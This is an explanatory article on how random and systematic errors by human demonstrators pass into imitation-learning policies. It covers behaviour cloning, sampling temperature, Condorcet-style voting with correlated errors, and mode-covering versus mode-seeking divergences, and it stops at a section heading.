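# Random and systematic demonstrator error in imitation learning

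## Demonstrators, imitators and two kinds of error

Imitation learning trains a system to act as someone else did, using records of the situations that person faced and the actions they took. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to write down as rules. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN among the method's earliest successes. In this 1980s Carnegie Mellon project, a very small neural network learned to turn camera images into driving commands.

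*TeleDex* (2026), a paper on controlling robot hands remotely, provides a simple example. A person guided a simulated robot arm to pick up a banana, then an orange, and put both on a plate. The researchers recorded 120 such runs. At each moment, the recording paired the camera image and the readings from the arm's position sensors with the operator's command. A neural network learned from these pairs to produce the command from the images and sensor readings. After training, it moved the arm without an operator.

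In imitation learning, the operator whose actions the learner copies is called the *demonstrator*. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) allows the demonstrator to be a scripted controller or an already trained network as well as a human.

### From recorded actions to a policy

The trained network is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is usually written π(a | s), where s is the situation and a is the action. Demonstrators also have policies, but nobody can observe a person's policy directly. The learner has only a sample of the actions it produced.

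*Behaviour cloning* treats imitation learning as a prediction problem. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the method as collecting demonstrations, choosing a form for the policy, and adjusting its parameters to minimise some measure of mismatch with the recorded actions. The learner gets no information about whether the task succeeded, such as whether the fruit reached the plate. Santana notes that the method assumes the expert acts optimally.

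When the learner chooses from a fixed list of actions, the usual measure of mismatch is *cross-entropy*. For one recorded pair it equals −ln π(a | s), the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what the demonstrator in fact did. A policy that gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. Suppose the same situation occurs 100 times in the record, and the demonstrators went left 70 times and right 30 times. If the policy goes left with probability p, the total loss is −70 ln p − 30 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, then, the policy settles on the proportions in the record. (For continuous quantities such as a steering angle, Santana uses the squared distance between the recorded action and a single predicted one.)

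One way to choose an action from the learned probabilities is to *sample*, or draw at random in those proportions, so that the arm goes left in about 70 of 100 cases and right in about 30. The other is to take the most probable action every time, which amounts to a vote among the demonstrators, so the arm never goes right. A setting called *sampling temperature* (T) moves between these by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the 70/30 split stays the same, at T = 0.5 it becomes roughly 84/16, and near zero the arm always goes left. The same trained network can therefore behave quite differently depending on a choice made after training.

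A cloned policy also makes errors of its own. It drifts slightly from the demonstrated path into situations no demonstrator encountered, and because it has no good data for them, it drifts further. Researchers call this covariate shift, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* ranks it among the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies. It would occur even with flawless demonstrators, so it is a separate problem from demonstrator error, which would remain even if the policy copied the operator perfectly.

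In the cases so far, the record is fixed before the learner starts to act. A *mentor* is a demonstrator whom the learner can ask for an action while it is operating. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the mentor picks the action whenever the agent asks, and may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that works out how often to ask. It keeps several candidate models of the demonstrator, takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives it, and asks with the remaining probability, so it does not ask when the candidates agree. If one candidate puts left and right at 70/30 and another at 50/50, the imitator goes left 50 per cent of the time, goes right 30 per cent of the time, and asks in the remaining 20 per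 cent of cases.

### What counts as an error

Whether an action is a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it, and the literature uses several standards without always separating them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda want an imitator that picks actions with the same probabilities as the demonstrator. The demonstrator cannot err by this standard, because its own action probabilities define what is correct.

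Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, measure error against the demonstrator's intention instead. In their main example, people teach a robot arm to play air hockey and sometimes miss the puck or press the wrong joystick button. The paper writes the demonstrated action as a = a* + ε, where a* is the ideal action the person meant to show and ε is the error. This captures slips well, but not mistakes in the intention itself. An operator who wrongly believes that a banana should be lifted by its tip, and does exactly that, has an ε of zero. Yet wrong intentions are a familiar source of poor demonstrations. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) cites a list of five sources that includes them, along with incorrect, unnecessary and unmotivated actions and demonstrations too narrow to generalise from.

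Two other standards do catch it. The right action can be the one with the best outcome, or the one the demonstrator would endorse on reflection, knowing how things turned out. These usually agree, since people tend to regret actions that go badly. They disagree when the measured outcome leaves out something the demonstrator cares about. For example, operators might move the arm slowly to avoid bruising the fruit, while the test measures only time. Judged by time alone, they all err constantly, though on reflection they would defend every movement.

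The choice of standard therefore determines both the kind and the amount of error in a record. The slow operators either all make the same mistake or make no mistake at all, and the recorded commands are not enough to tell which. Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on inferring what people want from what they do, argues that such research should pay particular attention to how it models mistakes, because the "good" part of human decisions is hard to tell from the "bad" part. In what follows, an error is a departure from a standard fixed in advance, and the standard is named where it matters.

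### Random and systematic error

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book on human judgement, describes teams of five friends at a shooting arcade, each team sharing one rifle. One team's shots are widely scattered but roughly centred on the bull's-eye. Another team's shots land close together but well off to one side, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. One could predict about where the second team's next shot would land, but not the first team's.

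In imitation learning, a *random error* is a mistake that occurs independently across occasions and demonstrators and leaves the right action as the most common one in that type of situation. A *systematic error* recurs in the same type of situation, so it is predictable from the situation.

The condition about the most common action is needed because independent errors can still be systematic. If operators decide separately and each has a 60 per cent chance of making the same wrong move, their choices are statistically independent, but the error is systematic because anyone who knows the situation can predict it. The right action can be the most common even with a share of only 40 per cent, provided the mistakes are scattered over many different wrong moves.

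Formal models differ in whether they allow for systematic error. In one of its two cases, *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (2023) treats each demonstration as the optimal sequence of commands plus random error, which is normally distributed with mean zero and drawn independently each time. Sagheb and Losey let the distribution of the error ε depend on the situation, so in some situations the error can lean the same way every time.

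### Five demonstrators, two situations

An *individual habit* is a systematic error that only one demonstrator makes. A *shared error* is a systematic error that most demonstrators make in the same way. The table shows an invented case in which five people each guide the arm three times in two situations. Whether an action counts as an error depends on its outcome. A banana held by either end slips out of the gripper, and an arm that reaches over the glass knocks it down.

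| Demonstrator | Banana on its own (right: grip the middle) | Orange behind a glass (right: go round) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | middle, middle, middle | over, over, over |
| Ben | stem, stem, stem | over, over, over |
| Chloe | middle, tip, middle | over, over, over |
| Dev | middle, middle, middle | round, round, round |
| Eva | tip, tip, tip | over, round, over |
| All 15 attempts | middle 8, tip 4, stem 3 | over 11, round 4 |

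Ben and Eva each have a habitual wrong way of gripping bananas, so the mistakes within each of their rows are perfectly regular. In the banana column as a whole, these mistakes look random, because there are seven wrong grips of two kinds and the right grip is still the most common. Chloe's one grip at the tip is a real slip, but the totals don't distinguish it from Eva's three. In the orange column the most common grip is wrong, and adding more people like these would not correct it.

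The rows show variation across one person's attempts, and the columns show variation across demonstrators. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of grant reviewers, uses a finer vocabulary from Kahneman's book. Occasion noise is how much the same reviewer's judgment would differ on another day. Level noise is a reviewer's general tendency to score high or low, and pattern noise is a reviewer's individual reaction to particular kinds of case. An individual habit can take the form of level noise (an operator who grips everything too hard) or pattern noise (one who mishandles only bananas). Neither requires the operator to act randomly. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* cites the observation that two judges who follow different fixed rules already produce noise between them.

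These terms describe disagreement, which is a poor guide to error. Dev disagrees with everyone else about the orange, but Dev is right. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) arranges judgements in a grid of judges against cases, much like the table above, and measures how far the judges differ. If all five people had reached over the glass every time, such a measure would show no disagreement in the orange column, even though all five would be wrong. Kahneman and colleagues make the same point with the back of the target. Somebody who sees only the holes can tell how scattered the shots are, but can't tell whether the sight is bent without a standard to compare them with, in this case the bull's-eye.

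Behaviour cloning often works from even less information than the table contains. Santana describes the common step of flattening the demonstrations into one long list of situation-action pairs, which removes any record of who acted and on which attempt, leaving only the table's bottom row. Osa and colleagues observe that many methods also implicitly assume a single expert. If Ben had supplied all the data, his habit of gripping the stem would be an error shared by every demonstrator in the record.

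### Predictable to whom

Whether an error is systematic depends on the learner as well as the demonstrator. In an example from UNSW's *Daniel Kahneman on 'noise'* (2021), a fingerprint analyst who sees only the print, and calls it a match one day and inconclusive another, is noisy, while an analyst who changes the verdict after hearing about the ballistics evidence is biased. A learner that receives only prints and verdicts may be unable to tell the two apart, because the biased analyst's changes of mind follow a rule that depends on information missing from the record.

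The same thing can happen with the robot arm. Suppose an operator grips the banana by the stem whenever sunlight falls on the screen, which happens in one run out of five, and grips the middle otherwise. If neither the camera nor the position sensors pick up the sunlight, 20 per cent of the recorded grips are wrong for no visible reason, and the fitted policy will grip the stem about 20 per cent of the time in any light. (Mistakes from one sunny afternoon are not strictly independent, but a learner that treats every recorded pair separately cannot use that.) If the learner also has a light sensor, the best fit is a policy that always grips the stem in sunlight and never otherwise. The operator behaves the same way in both cases, but the error has gone from random to systematic because the learner can now observe its cause. Recording the demonstrator's name has the same effect, because the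 learner can then predict Ben's habit from his name.

An imitator can learn an error even from a correct demonstration if the demonstrator has information that the imitator lacks. Osa and colleagues describe a person who moves around an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not register. The robot learns to make a similar detour where there is no obstacle.

Whether a demonstrator's error counts as systematic therefore depends on what the learner can observe. Calling it an error at all requires a standard that the learner usually does not have. The learner has the recorded actions and a rule for fitting them. Which errors it reproduces should depend on the pattern of mistakes across occasions and people, the training objective, and how the system draws its actions. This matters more when the learner can ask a mentor, because it may ask in the same situations where a fallible human answers wrongly.

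## What averaging removes and what it keeps, in theory

A policy trained with cross-entropy on demonstrations from several people learns action probabilities that average what each person does. Some demonstrator errors disappear and others remain, depending partly on how the system then chooses actions from those probabilities.

### The fitted policy is a mixture

Suppose k demonstrators have policies π₁ to πₖ, and chance decides, with equal odds, which of them handles each recorded situation. Demonstrator i then supplies a given recording with probability 1/k, and takes action a in it with probability πᵢ(a | s). Adding these up gives the share of action a among all recordings of situation s:

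m(a | s) = (1/k) [π₁(a | s) + … + πₖ(a | s)]

With unlimited recordings, the average cross-entropy loss of a policy π in situation s is

L(π) = −Σ m(a | s) ln π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the available actions. To see which policy has the lowest loss, compare an arbitrary π with the mixture m itself:

L(m) − L(π) = Σ m(a | s) ln [π(a | s) / m(a | s)]

The logarithm of a number x is never more than x − 1, and equals it only when x = 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most Σ [π(a | s) − m(a | s)], which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. No policy has a lower loss than m, and only m itself has one as low. (The gap L(π) − L(m) is the forward KL divergence, one of the training objectives in the next section.)

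In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) pair this theory with an experiment on human chess games. They give every action in every situation a numerical reward, and say that a model *transcends* its demonstrators when its average reward is higher than that of the best one. By their Proposition 1, a model that samples from m cannot transcend them, because in each situation the expected reward of m is the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards. The same holds after averaging over situations, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

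If the reward is one for a right action and zero for a wrong one, the sampling imitator errs as often as the demonstrators do on average. In the example of the five people with the banana and the orange, if the shares in the table are their true habits and the two situations are equally common, Ana is right 50 per cent of the time, Ben never, Chloe 33 per cent, Dev always and Eva 17 per cent, which averages 40 per cent. The imitator grips the banana correctly in 53 per cent of cases and goes round the glass in 27 per cent, which also averages 40 per cent. It reproduces Chloe's slip, Ben's habit and the group's shared error as often as each appears in the record.

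The proof needs each demonstrator to have the same weight in every situation. That fails when people mostly demonstrate what they are good at. If one operator knows bananas, another knows oranges, and each records only the fruit they know, the record contains no mistakes, and an imitator that simply samples from it is right every time. Either operator, given both fruits, might be right only half the time. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this *skill selection*. For two demonstrators A and B they prove that transcendence by sampling requires

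E[(r_A − r_B)(g_A − g_B)] > 0,

where r is a demonstrator's expected reward in a situation, g is the probability that a recording of it comes from that demonstrator, and E averages over the test situations. Roughly, whoever does better in a situation has to be the one who supplies more of its data. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If A is better than B everywhere and supplies 90 per cent of all recordings, the inequality holds, but the imitator still acts like B a tenth of the time and so does worse than A.

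### Taking the most probable action

When everyone demonstrates everything, an imitator can still beat its demonstrators if it always takes the action with the largest share in m, as it does at a sampling temperature near zero. This policy, usually called *greedy*, amounts to a plurality vote among the demonstrators, so an action can win with less than half of the votes.

Each recorded action counts as one vote, which is different from giving each demonstrator one vote. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts whose mistakes lie on opposite sides of the right action. Suppose one goes left 60 per cent of the time and takes the correct middle path 40 per cent, while the other goes right 60 per cent and takes the middle 40 per cent. If each expert voted for their most frequent action, the result would be a tie between two errors. But pooling equal amounts of data from each gives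 30 per cent left, 40 per cent middle and 30 per cent right, so the greedy imitator always takes the middle path. A demonstrator who supplies twice as much data also has twice as many votes.

In their theory, Zhang and colleagues weight each action by e^(q/τ), where q is its probability and τ is the temperature, instead of the usual q^(1/τ). At τ = 1, their rule turns a 70/30 split into about 60/40, while the usual rule leaves it unchanged. This difference doesn't affect their results, which depend on what happens as τ approaches zero. In that limit, both rules put all the probability on the most likely action, or divide it equally if several tie.

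Under Proposition 2, which concerns that limit, the greedy policy beats the best demonstrator if and only if the policies at every temperature from zero up to some positive value also do. One direction is immediate, since the greedy policy is the policy at temperature zero. In the other direction, the expected reward approaches that of the greedy policy as the temperature falls to zero, so if the greedy policy is strictly better than the best demonstrator, policies at sufficiently low temperatures must be better too. Proposition 2 does not establish when the greedy policy beats the best demonstrator. Propositions 3 and 4 each describe a case where it does, and both require strong assumptions about how people err.

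Proposition 3 concerns a single noisy demonstrator who takes the best action with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all the actions, including the best one. If there are ten actions and ρ is 0.9, the demonstrator takes the best action 19 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.09) and each of the other nine 9 per cent of the time. A greedy imitator picks the demonstrator's most frequent action, so it is right every time, even though the demonstrator is right less than one time in five. The best action is always more probable than each of the others by 1 − ρ, so the result holds for any ρ below one.

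This result depends on the mistakes being spread evenly. If the demonstrator's accuracy stays at 19 per cent but a quarter of the mistakes fall on one wrong action, that action has a share of just over 20 per cent, and the greedy imitator takes it every time. The imitator goes from always right to always wrong, even though the demonstrator's accuracy is unchanged.

Proposition 4 has k demonstrators with different specialities. The situations divide into k groups. Each demonstrator acts perfectly in one group and picks uniformly at random in the others, and the test has to include situations from at least two groups. With five demonstrators, ten actions and groups of equal size, each person is right in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28 per cent of cases. In any given situation, one specialist always takes the right action and four people guess, so the right action has a share of 28 per cent and each wrong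 one 8 per cent. Again the greedy imitator is always right. (The sampling imitator is right 28 per cent of the time, as Proposition 1 requires.)

The weak point here is how people behave outside their speciality. Suppose the four non-specialists each choose the same wrong action 40 per cent of the time and otherwise pick evenly among the other nine. The wrong action then gets 32 per cent of the votes and the right one about 25 per cent. Abreu and colleagues regard this as the normal case because non-experts often share misconceptions, and they use skill selection because a majority vote is unreliable there.

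In all these cases, the greedy imitator takes the right action in a given situation exactly when that action appears in a larger share of the recordings than any single wrong action. A share above one half is always enough. With ten actions, a share slightly above 10 per cent can be enough if the errors scatter evenly, but a share below 10 per cent is never enough. The size of the lead makes no difference once there are many recordings, and the greedy imitator's accuracy is the proportion of situations in which the right action leads.

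Among the five demonstrators, the right action is the most common one for the banana but not for the orange. The greedy imitator is therefore right half the time, which is better than the 40 per cent from sampling but well below Dev's perfect record. The improvement comes entirely from the banana, where accuracy rises from 53 to 100 per cent. Accuracy on the orange falls from 27 per cent to zero, because the vote discards Dev's correct demonstrations along with everyone else's slips. Lowering the temperature removes whatever is in the minority, including right actions where most people are wrong. It helps overall only if situations like the banana's are common or important enough to outweigh the others.

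### Averaging numerical actions

For numerical actions, such as the force of a grip, the squared-distance loss compares the recorded value X with a single prediction c. In a given situation its expected value splits into two parts:

E[(X − c)²] = Var(X) + (E[X] − c)²

The learner cannot change the variance of X. The other term is zero when c equals E[X], so the best prediction is the mean of the recorded values in that situation, called the *conditional mean*.

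This learner averages the demonstrators' actions during training, with no change of temperature afterwards. Proposition 1 does not cover it, because the learner doesn't reproduce the spread of those actions. If one demonstrator's grip force varies evenly around the correct value, the fitted policy applies the correct force every time and so does better than the demonstrator.

How much several demonstrators help depends on what their errors have in common. Suppose n people each act once in the same situation, and each one's error has mean b (the common *bias*) and variance σ². Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of their average is the sum of n individual variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ², all divided by n². This simplifies to σ²(r + (1 − r)/n). Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the average:

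b² + σ²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, only the term σ²(1 − r)/n shrinks. If operators squeeze 1 newton too hard on average, σ is 2 newtons, and r is 0.25, the expected squared error is 1 + 4 = 5 with one operator, 1 + 4 × 0.325 = 2.3 with ten, and 2.03 with a hundred. It never falls below 2, so averaging ten operators achieves 90% of the possible reduction.

The two parts that remain, b² and rσ², are both errors that people share. The bias is present every time, as when everyone judges a gripper to be stiffer than it is. The rσ² term comes from causes that affect everyone on one occasion but not on another, such as a force gauge that reads low one morning and high the next. Recruiting more people for the same morning doesn't reduce this error, but recording on more mornings does, unless the learner's input reveals the fault in the gauge. The error would then be predictable, just as a light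 sensor made the error from sunlight on the operator's screen predictable.

A mean and a vote also fail in different cases. If four people grip with 10 newtons, which is correct, and one grips with 20, the vote gives the correct force but the mean is 12. If four people grip with 8, 9, 11 and 12 newtons, the mean is correct even though none of them is. The mean works only when errors cancel in size, so it is unreliable when there are several separate good ways to act. For example, if some people pass the glass on the left and others pass it on the right, the mean path runs into the glass.

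### From juries to correlated demonstrators

The voting results so far assume an unlimited record. The oldest result for a limited one is Condorcet's *jury theorem* of 1785, which concerns a group choosing between two options by majority vote. It assumes that each member is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). It approaches one because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles near each member's accuracy, which is more than half.

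When an imitator follows the majority of its recordings of a situation, each recording counts as a vote in Condorcet's jury theorem. If each vote is right less than half the time, adding votes makes the majority less likely to be right. For example, if each recorded action has a 45 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 15 is right about 35 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 16 per cent, because a small record is more likely to be right by luck. When demonstrators differ in skill, their average accuracy matters. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) shows that the outcome for large groups depends on whether that average is above or below one half.

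Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Two hypothetical crowds face the same two-way choices, and each member of either crowd is right 60 per cent of the time. In the *independent crowd*, everyone has a 60 per cent chance of being right in every situation. In the *misled crowd*, everyone has an 80 per cent chance of being right in three quarters of situations, and everyone is wrong in the remaining quarter. Since 0.75 × 0.8 is 0.6, a member's overall accuracy does not reveal which crowd they belong to. The table gives the probability that a majority of each crowd is right.

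| Number of votes | Independent crowd | Misled crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 67% |
| 9 | 73% | 74% |
| 15 | 79% | 75% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% |

The figures for the misled crowd are 0.75 times the probability that a majority is right when each vote has an 80 per cent chance of being right. That probability is already 99.6 per cent at 15 votes, so more votes would add almost nothing. The misled crowd is slightly ahead up to nine votes, so a trial with a handful of demonstrators would not reveal the difference. The misled crowd's greedy imitator is right 75 per cent of the time and each of its demonstrators 60 per cent, so a model can transcend its teachers in Zhang and colleagues' sense while making every mistake that they all share.

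The votes of any two members of the misled crowd have a correlation of 0.5. Both members are right with probability 0.75 × 0.8² = 0.48. If their votes were independent across the whole range of situations, that probability would be 0.6² = 0.36. The difference, 0.12, is the covariance, and dividing it by the variance of a single vote, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, gives the correlation.

In general, when demonstrators are equally skilled and act separately, the covariance between any two demonstrators' votes equals the variance of their accuracy across situations. Their errors are therefore correlated if some situations are harder for everyone, even when the demonstrators have no contact with each other. This also explains why the misled crowd stops improving. Its share of right votes stays near 80 per cent in most situations and at zero in the rest, so the variance of that share never drops below 0.12.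 The formula from the previous section gives this variance as 0.24 × (0.5 + 0.5/n).

Abreu and colleagues state the condition for removing errors by low-temperature sampling as a requirement that the experts' errors be uncorrelated. They also assume that all experts meet the same range of situations and that the test stays within that range. For equally skilled demonstrators making a two-way choice, zero correlation does suffice, provided they are right more than half the time on average: their accuracy is then the same everywhere, and the right action leads everywhere. But the condition is stricter than the vote needs. If people are right 55 per cent of the time in half of all situations and 65 per cent in the other half, their errors are correlated, and a large enough vote is still right in every situation. Correlation does damage only when accuracy in some situations drops below one half.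 (With more than two options, the right action has to fall behind some particular wrong one.)

According to Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2016), Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority in a large group is still almost certain to be right if the average correlation between voters is small enough. Pivato extends this to votes among many options and to averages of numerical estimates, provided the average correlation becomes small as the group grows. That could happen if new members bring new sources of information, but in the misled crowd any two members have a correlation of 0.5 however many people join.

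The average correlation is only a summary and can be misleading for small groups. In one of the models that Kaniovski (2008) analysed, positive correlation lowers a jury's accuracy, and enlarging the jury can lower it further, up to a certain size. In another, correlation has no effect. In the misled crowd, correlated members do slightly better than independent ones until there are about ten of them. For a large record, the result depends on the proportion of situations in which most people are wrong, which can differ between two crowds with the same average correlation.

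### The ceiling on a shared error

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, give the ceiling a more natural interpretation. In their model, all the jurors see the same evidence and interpret it independently, and each is more likely than not to reach the verdict that an ideal observer would reach from it. Sometimes the evidence is misleading, for instance if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and then the ideal observer gets the verdict wrong too.

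As the jury grows, the probability that its majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches one, so the probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors removes errors in reading the evidence but not errors in the evidence itself. The misled crowd closely fits this model, with misleading evidence in a quarter of cases.

Demonstrators can share evidence without meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared causes that make even secret votes correlated, such as the same witness reports, the same methods, and heat or noise in the room. Similarly, robot operators who work alone may have watched the same training video or looked through the same badly placed camera.

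The encyclopedia entry also argues that Condorcet's two assumptions, that votes are independent and that people are right more often than not, almost never both hold for the same description of a situation. If the description is detailed enough to include the common causes of people's votes, the votes are independent given the description, but some such descriptions pick out cases in which most people are wrong. With a coarser description, people are right more often than not, but their errors cluster.

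This problem affects an imitator directly because it fits separate action probabilities to each situation it can distinguish. In the quarter of situations where the demonstrators are misled, its data contain only wrong actions. Recording the same people for longer gives a more precise estimate of the mixture m, but m gives the wrong action the highest probability in those situations. A bigger network doesn't help either, because the derivation of m already allowed for any policy and unlimited data.

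Adding different demonstrators can help, though a greedy imitator improves abruptly. Suppose newcomers who are right 80 per cent of the time in every situation supply a proportion x of the recordings, and the misled crowd supplies the rest. In the misled quarter of situations, the right action then has a share of 0.8x, so it leads only when x is above 62.5 per cent. The greedy imitator stays at 75 per cent accuracy until newcomers exceed that proportion, and is then right everywhere. A sampling imitator improves steadily, from 60 per cent accuracy with no newcomers to 70 per cent when they supply half the recordings.

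## Training objectives that cover every behaviour and objectives that pick one

Cross-entropy trains a policy towards m, the proportions in which the demonstrators took each action. Other training objectives measure the difference between policy and demonstrators in other ways. When the policy can't match the demonstrators exactly, the choice of measure determines how the two differ. Some measures lead to a policy that covers everything the demonstrators did, along with actions in between that nobody took. Others lead to one that keeps a single common way of acting and drops the rest, which helps only if that way is right.

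### Four ways to measure the gap

Statisticians call such a measure a *divergence*. It is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a single situation (leaving s out of the notation), four common ones are:

- Forward KL: D(m‖π) = Σ m(a) ln [m(a) / π(a)]
- Reverse KL: D(π‖m) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / m(a)]
- Jensen–Shannon: ½ D(m‖h) + ½ D(π‖h), where h = ½(m + π)
- Total variation: ½ Σ |m(a) − π(a)|

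Forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weights each action's logarithm by how often the demonstrators took that action. If the demonstrators took an action that the policy never takes, the divergence is infinite. An action that only the policy takes has a weight of zero, so it raises the divergence only by leaving less probability for the actions the demonstrators took.

Reverse KL weights each logarithm by how often the policy takes the action, so its penalties are the opposite of forward KL's. The policy can ignore something the demonstrators did without increasing the divergence much, but taking an action they never took makes the divergence infinite.

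Jensen–Shannon compares both distributions with their midpoint h. Since h is always at least half of either, no ratio exceeds two and the whole divergence stays below ln 2, or about 0.69. Total variation is the amount of probability that would have to move from some actions to others to make the two distributions equal. The table gives the contribution of one action to each sum. (A single KL term can be slightly negative, although the sum cannot.)

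| | Demonstrators 30%, policy 0.1% | Demonstrators 0.1%, policy 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.71 | −0.01 |
| Reverse KL | −0.01 | 1.71 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total variation | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A *mode* is a peak of a distribution, here one distinct way of acting that demonstrators favour. Forward KL is the standard example of a *mode-covering* objective, and reverse KL of a *mode-seeking* one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) also gives the older names "inclusive" and "exclusive". *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a 2026 tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues, uses "forward" for the divergence that most papers call reverse.

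### What each method needs to know

Forward KL is the gap between a policy's cross-entropy loss and that of m, so behaviour cloning minimises it, as Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) show in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*. Supervised fine-tuning, the equivalent for language models, also minimises it, with example answers as the demonstrations. Both methods need only a record of actions.

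Reverse KL requires more information, because the learner has to know how likely the demonstrators were to take each action the policy proposes, including actions that never appear in the record. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, point out that samples alone don't supply these probabilities. When the demonstrator is a neural network, the learner can read the probabilities directly from the network. Training one network to imitate another is called *distillation*, and most recent comparisons of the two divergences come from it.

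With human demonstrators, adversarial imitation methods estimate the missing ratio between the demonstrator's and the learner's distributions by training a second network, the discriminator, to tell recorded behaviour from the learner's own attempts. If the discriminator is trained on equal amounts of both, its log-odds approximate the logarithm of this ratio, as Arenz and Neumann (2020) explain in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) minimises Jensen–Shannon divergence this way, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL, 2018) minimises reverse KL. Ke and colleagues show that DAgger, which repeatedly collects the demonstrator's choice of action in situations the learner has reached, minimises an upper bound on total variation.

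Ke and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of reverse KL is only a lower bound, and that it may need exponentially many samples because the ratio has no upper limit.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu independently reached a similar classification in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019). They concluded that adversarial methods beat behaviour cloning mostly because these methods also match the situations that demonstrators visit, which limits drift into unfamiliar ones. Comparing GAIL with behaviour cloning therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence.

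### One bell curve for two peaks

Suppose an action is a single number, such as how far to steer. In one situation, 70 per cent of the demonstrations cluster around −1 and 30 per cent around +1. Each cluster is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner can use only one bell curve, with any centre and spread.

Under forward KL, the best bell curve has the same mean and variance as the data. The mean is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4. The variance is 0.85, the sum of 0.01 within each peak and 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 1.4² = 0.84 between the peaks, so the standard deviation is about 0.92. About 71 per cent of actions drawn from this curve are more than 0.3 away from both peaks, where the demonstrators almost never acted.

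Reverse KL is smallest for a narrow curve over the peak at −1. Wherever that learner acts, the demonstrators' distribution is 0.7 times its own, so ln(π/m) is −ln 0.7 and the divergence is 0.36 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In general, copying one well-separated peak and ignoring everything else gives a divergence of −ln of that peak's share.

| Learner's bell curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
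|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre −0.4, spread 0.92 | 1.61 | 18.0 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Centre −1, spread 0.1 | 59.4 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Centre +1, spread 0.1 | 139.4 | 1.20 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

Of these three curves, the one over −1 also has the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation, so the wide curve is best only under forward KL. Shifting the curve in the bottom row slightly in either direction from +1 raises the reverse KL, so a learner that starts near +1 will stay there, although −1 would be better. Where training starts can therefore determine which mode a mode-seeking objective leads to.

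### Passing an obstacle on either side

Mode-seeking imitation, which picks one behaviour, is useful when the demonstrations contain several good solutions. Ke and colleagues describe a racing driver who steers round an obstacle, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. A behaviour-cloned policy that models the driver's actions as a Gaussian of fixed width averages the two and drives into the obstacle.

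They first tested the idea in a problem small enough to solve exactly. A demonstrator picks action a or b with equal probability and never picks c. The learner chooses among three fixed policies: A always takes a, B always takes b, and M takes all three actions, with a and b equally likely. Forward KL is infinite for A and B because each never takes one of the demonstrator's actions, so it selects M however often M takes c. Reverse KL is infinite for M however rarely M takes c, so it selects A or B. Under the definitions above, Jensen–Shannon and total variation fall in between, and both select M once it takes c less than half the time.

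Ke and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid of nine squares with a bad square in the centre. The policy with the lowest reverse KL followed one of the demonstrated routes, while the policies with the lowest forward KL and the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence headed between the routes.

The evidence from harder tasks is weaker. Simulated robots learned from demonstrations produced by another trained policy. These demonstrations had only one mode, so they could not be used to test the main claim. Training also stalled until the researchers mixed in the task's true reward with a weight of 20 per cent. The reverse KL version then scored higher than GAIL on three tasks and about the same on three others.

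In the obstacle example, both routes are right. Ke and colleagues argue that in many tasks it is enough to imitate any one mode, and that doing so is safe because the demonstrator has already done something similar. This argument doesn't hold if the most common behaviour is a mistake.

### When the larger peak is the mistake

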